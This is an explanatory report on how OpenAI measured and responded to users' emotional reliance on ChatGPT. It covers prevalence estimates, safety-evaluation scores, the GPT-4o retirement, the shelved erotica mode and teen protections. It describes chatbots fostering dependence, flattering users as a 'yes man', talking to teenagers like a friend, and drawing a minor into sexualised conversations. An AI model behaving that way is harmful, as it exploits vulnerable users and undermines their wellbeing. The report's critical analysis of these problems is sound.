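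The post did not give the total number of users, but 0.15% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring would be 750,000 people, and ChatGPT had probably grown by October. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put that group at over a million. The number of users showing signs of attachment should therefore be about the same, though the two groups may consist mostly of different people.

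Because the behaviour is rare, small detection errors can distort any such estimate. OpenAI acknowledged that detecting a useful share of real cases means tolerating some false alarms. A system that wrongly flagged 0.15% of ordinary users would produce the published figure even if there were no real cases. It could also miss people whose attachment does not show in what they type. The estimate is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

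OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5, released on 3 October, on how it responded to users who showed signs of emotional reliance:

| Test | Compared with | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent real conversations | GPT-5 of 15 August | About 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines |
| Clinicians' ratings on difficult conversations (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired responses |
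| Automated grading on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of 15 August | 97% compliant, up from 50% |

Language models did the automated grading. The exact scores were 0.507 for the older model and 0.976 for the new one, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests. The failure rate therefore fell by about 95%, far more than the 42% reduction the clinicians found. The two tests compared the new model with different predecessors, so the numbers need not match. But OpenAI had already described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o on emotional reliance, so one would expect the larger improvement in the clinicians' test, which compared the new model with GPT-4o.

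OpenAI built the automated test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which may explain part of the difference. Models' answers vary between attempts, so some of those failures would have disappeared on a second try even without retraining. OpenAI also used its detailed guides to good and bad responses both to train the model and to measure its progress. The guides are a better target than users' approval, but a high score still mainly shows that the model has learned OpenAI's idea of a good answer.

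The clinicians offer a more independent check, but any two of them reached the same verdict on a response only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Some of the disagreement may arise because the responses are hard to judge. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good response, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it easier. One clinician might find that reply kind, while another might think it invites more conversation with the chatbot. The published tests assessed ChatGPT's replies but did not track whether users became less reliant on it.

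### Results for later models

OpenAI later began testing whole conversations because its safeguards had been weaker in long ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on 6 August, describes tests in which a simulated user reacts to each of the model's replies and tries to draw out bad ones. The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. Even with a high score, many long conversations can contain a failure. If 98% of replies complied and failures were independent, only 36% of conversations with 50 replies would have no failures.

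The updated GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on emotional reliance as the model it replaced, but it did worse on self-harm by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI released it anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would keep monitoring the model.

The decision resembles the one from April 2025, when OpenAI also trusted results from real users over a warning from its testers. An important difference is that this time it looked for harmful responses among real users, not just approval. Still, the company had promised in 2025 to block launches on imperfect evidence even when A/B tests looked good, and here it left a failed test to be investigated after release.

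OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra, the next major model, performed at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. In separate tests for users under 18, which OpenAI had introduced with GPT-5.6, Astra did better than Sol in all six categories, including emotional reliance. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

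OpenAI had built its rules for teenagers into this model's post-training. Astra should refuse romantic roleplay with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and should not present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. It should not encourage users of any age to form an exclusive or dependent relationship with it.

Astra's results cannot simply be compared with the 2025 scores. OpenAI warns that its policies, test questions and graders change over time, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. OpenAI also chose deliberately difficult cases for the under-18 tests, so the results do not show how often Astra fails in ordinary use. A good score on emotional reliance would not rule out the faults in relationship advice that OpenAI staff described in the internal document reported in November 2026.

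By autumn these tests were routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card published on 7 October, again has sections on users under 18 and on simulated mental health conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated the same day, was much less favourable. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT's teen mode and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, although the chatbot did refuse explicit sexual roleplay. The institute judged the whole product, including alerts to parents that failed to arrive, while OpenAI's tests compared one model's replies with another's. Astra could therefore improve on Sol and still be part of a product that the institute considers unsafe for teenagers.

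## How did OpenAI respond to users who wanted a companion or erotic content?

OpenAI gave these users part of what they wanted. It restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days of removing it in August 2025, and later let people adjust ChatGPT's warmth. But it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October 2025 it announced plans to allow erotica for adults, which it postponed twice and then shelved in March 2026. It has tightened the rules for under-18s, though outside testers found that ChatGPT still talks to teenagers like a friend.

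### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without advance notice. Users who reopened an old conversation got replies from the nearest GPT-5 equivalent instead of the model they had been using (Willison, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025).

Some users who complained about losing GPT-4o had used it as a tool, including one who relied on it for creative ideas and on other models for logic or research. Others missed it as a companion. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* quotes a Reddit user who described GPT-4o as being like a best friend and said losing it "feels like someone died". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites another Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user credited GPT-4o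 with helping them through anxiety and depression.

On 8 August Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August every paying user could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it. Free users had to stay with GPT-5.

### Altman's test for good and bad reliance

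On 10 August Altman explained his thinking in a long post on X, which Kellogg reproduced in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal* (2025). He cautioned that it was not yet OpenAI's official position. He wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He called the sudden removal a mistake, but only for models that users "depended on in their workflows", which leaves open whether OpenAI had also wronged users who lost a friend.

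Altman described user freedom as a core principle and said that OpenAI also felt responsible for the risks of new technology. He thought it was fairly clear that, in the extreme case of a user who cannot tell reality from fiction, ChatGPT should not reinforce the user's delusions. Subtler cases worried him more. He proposed to "treat adult users like adults" in those cases, which would sometimes include pushing back on users to make sure they got what they really wanted.

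He then said OpenAI should be proud if people get good advice, move towards their own goals and become more satisfied with life over the years, even if they rely on ChatGPT a lot. He thought it was bad if people feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away" from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it", or if they want to use it less and feel unable to.

This standard is more permissive than OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance. A man who gradually replaces his friends with ChatGPT and reports being happier every year would meet Altman's standard but still be emotionally reliant by OpenAI's definition.

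The test also measures harm against the user's own idea of a good life, but the user, by definition, has not noticed the harm, so someone else would have to detect it. Altman thought OpenAI was well placed to do this because ChatGPT can ask people about their short-term and long-term goals, and because OpenAI can explain complicated issues to its models. PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI* objected that he assumed a chatbot could recognise a fragile user and that he was passing the problem on to society.

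If OpenAI only asked users how they were doing, it could credit ChatGPT with recoveries that would have happened anyway, because people often turn to a confidant when life is going badly. Suppose life satisfaction in one year has a correlation of 0.6 with satisfaction the next, and people start confiding in ChatGPT when they are one standard deviation below average. Their satisfaction would then rise by about 0.4 standard deviations over the following year even if ChatGPT had no effect.

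A better method would be to give randomly chosen groups of users a warmer or cooler ChatGPT and survey them all months later, including those who had stopped using it. People should conduct the survey outside the chat, since attached users may not want to criticise ChatGPT while talking to it. OpenAI already runs A/B tests, so it could do this, though the study would be slow. GPT-4o was the default for little more than a year, so a trend in life satisfaction "over years" would span several models. The last part of Altman's test is the easiest to measure, because OpenAI could ask people whether they want to cut down and see whether they manage it.

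Many users also disliked Altman's talk of delusion and self-destruction in the post. In *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (2025), Lin collected reactions from X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and argued that this language treated genuine emotion as a pathology for a company to correct. Two days before the post, Altman had told the journalist Cleo Abram in an interview that people resisted GPT-5 because they wanted a "yes man".

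The criticism of the post is only partly fair. In it, Altman said that using ChatGPT as a kind of therapist could be "really good" and that only a small percentage of users lose track of reality. By his own test, a person could grieve for GPT-4o and still have relied on it in a good way. But he never said so, and grieving readers found mainly warnings about fragile users.

Some of Lin's quotations also support Altman's concern. One user wrote that people cannot truly empathise because they get tired and have lives of their own, whereas GPT-4o could respond at any moment. Lin's more lasting objection is about power, since Altman was warning people about their dependence on something he could take away.

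### Retirement and grief

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It announced the retirement in January, which gave users about six weeks' notice at most. Platformer had argued after the August 2025 protests that people deserve at least several months.

OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Free users had lost access to the model in August, so the percentage understates its popularity among users who could still choose it.

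OpenAI offered newer models as a substitute for GPT-4o. It said it had considered complaints about lost warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users choose a "friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. GPT-4o's defenders still found GPT-5.2 cold. Some tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, where the model was still available.

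A week before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Altman appeared on a live podcast while listeners sent thousands of messages about the model. He said of relationships with chatbots, "clearly that's something now we got to worry about more", but did not directly address the decision to retire it. In August he had written that OpenAI had been tracking users' attachment for about a year.

In research published that September, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined how people react to such changes. According to Boles (2026) in *Chatbot attachment issues*, they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, the launch of GPT-5 and a February 2023 update to the companion app Replika. The Replika update abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors.

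| Reddit community | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Share of posts about attachment-related loss that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

The increase for ChatGPT probably includes people annoyed about their work routines, but posts expressing sadness or anger over a loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. An upsetting update also attracts upset people to a forum, so the figures don't measure how much any individual's mood changed. De Freitas noted that the study measured language, not clinical symptoms, and that Reddit users don't represent the general population.

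De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can make people more resilient and is not harmful in itself, but in his view it exposes them to a company's decisions. OpenAI can therefore hurt people by making a model less warm, even when it means to protect them. Some Replika subscribers experienced the loss of its erotic feature as a romantic rejection, which was a further warning for a company considering erotica.

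### Erotica for adults

In the August interview with Abram, Altman said he was proud of how rarely OpenAI gave in to the temptation of quick growth, and gave as an example that it had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. On 14 October 2025, he announced what became known as adult mode. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about mental health, but had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax most restrictions. He said that in December, as part of treating adults like adults, it would allow "erotica for verified adults".

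Altman also promised that within weeks OpenAI would release a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to "what people liked about 4o", as quoted by Defector. It could act like a friend if the user wanted. Less than two weeks after this promise, OpenAI added its root-level rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance to the Model Spec. The two policies are compatible only if ChatGPT can act like a friend without making users feel that they don't need other friends.

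Altman's public assurance about mental health was premature. His post contained no supporting figures, and OpenAI published its first estimates and test results 13 days later. Those results showed fewer bad replies in tests, which supports the word "mitigate" only in a modest sense. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, responded by asking whether ChatGPT's restrictions were why it had been "recommending kids harm and kill themselves", Sherwood News reported.

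After a day of criticism, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its plan to the age limits on R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He added that OpenAI would still prohibit content that harms others. He also said it would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from everyone else (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*).

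The film comparison addresses people who object to sexual content as such. The plan's critics included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. The investor Mark Cuban had a different objection and wrote, "This is not about porn". Roytburg (2025), in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*, reports his argument that children would get past the age checks and form relationships with a chatbot without their parents' knowledge, and that parents who feared this would send their children to a rival. The film comparison does not address this concern, since a chatbot, unlike a film, can remember people and reply to them.

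Parents had already described such relationships to the US Senate. Megan Garcia testified that chatbots from another company, Character.AI, had drawn her 14-year-old son into sexualised conversations in the months before he died by suicide. Cuban was also unsure about young adults, whom even a perfect age check would not exclude, because nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be.

### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

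OpenAI missed its December launch date and postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight outside specialists it had announced on the same day as Altman's erotica post. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council's role is to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI.

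OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisors unanimously opposed the plan for an erotic mode, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Its members argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy attachment and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that OpenAI continued work on the feature, which it planned to limit to text.

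There was evidence for the council's second concern. At one point OpenAI's age prediction, which estimates from account signals and behaviour whether a user is under 18, was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. If a tenth of users were minors and the system also misjudged 12% of adults, only about 1.5% of the accounts it classed as adult would belong to minors, but 120,000 of every million minors would have access to erotica. OpenAI could lower that number by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then lock out more adults or have to ask them for identification.

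In March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without setting a new date, to work on ChatGPT's intelligence, personality and initiative. A spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*).

Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (26 March 2026) describes several problems with the plan. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers retrained them on such content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some staff doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors expected it to bring little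 profit and considerable risk to the company's reputation.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding. That condition is sensible and close to the standard Altman had proposed in August, but OpenAI could have given the same reason in October, when he announced a launch two months away. Technical, commercial and legal pressures also favored the decision to wait, so outsiders cannot tell how much the concern about attachment influenced it.

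OpenAI also applied the condition selectively. It shelved erotica but had already released warmer personality settings, even though people who grieved for GPT-4o mostly missed how it talked to them. As of 6 September 2026, adult mode had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Separate rules for teenagers

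OpenAI went ahead with the other half of its plan, which was to treat minors differently. PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT won't talk to teens about suicide any more* reported Altman's September 2025 statement that ChatGPT would stop flirting with under-18s and stop discussing suicide with them. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would use age prediction to move minors to a protected version automatically. The prediction is based on how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they gave. Adults wrongly classified as minors can verify their age through an outside service.

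On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that it turns on for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the chatbot should not call itself a friend either, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Altman had described "emotional overreliance" as a "really common thing" among young people, according to Fortune (2026). Adults can still ask for a friendlier ChatGPT.

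The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested the new version in August and September. Its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains its "Unacceptable Risk" rating. To test parental alerts, staff created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four invented teenagers in crisis. Their conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert in this test, while weeks of broader testing before and after the launch produced four alerts.

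OpenAI replied that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that most of the testing may have ended too early, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute found that some of its accounts had been active for less than three hours after linking and others for longer, and it stood by its results.

OpenAI's point weakens the institute's conclusion that alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation an account has accumulated. The accounts that triggered alerts had long histories, but they had also been linked to a parent for some time, so either could explain the alerts. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours can distinguish between the two explanations, and the institute did not say how many there were. Parents probably could not have known about the wait, because OpenAI added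 it to its help pages only after reviewing the institute's draft.

The two sides also disagree about age prediction. Testers who had registered as adults told ChatGPT over many days that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this but never moved them to the teen version. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said that it deliberately requires several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime. Requiring more than one statement avoids restricting an adult who makes a joke or quotes a child, but it also means that a 13-year-old who lies about their age may spend two weeks without the full protections.

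The institute found that, despite the new rules, ChatGPT "still talks like a friend when teens treat it like a person". Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, so it has no obvious financial motive to be harsh. But the institute did not measure how often its raters agreed, and judging whether a reply sounds like a friend's is partly subjective.

Teenagers can also make ChatGPT friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic through its settings. When the product launched, Torney and Radesky warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the chatbot says about itself. The institute's testers did not change those settings, so their results do not show whether a warmer setting makes teenagers more attached.
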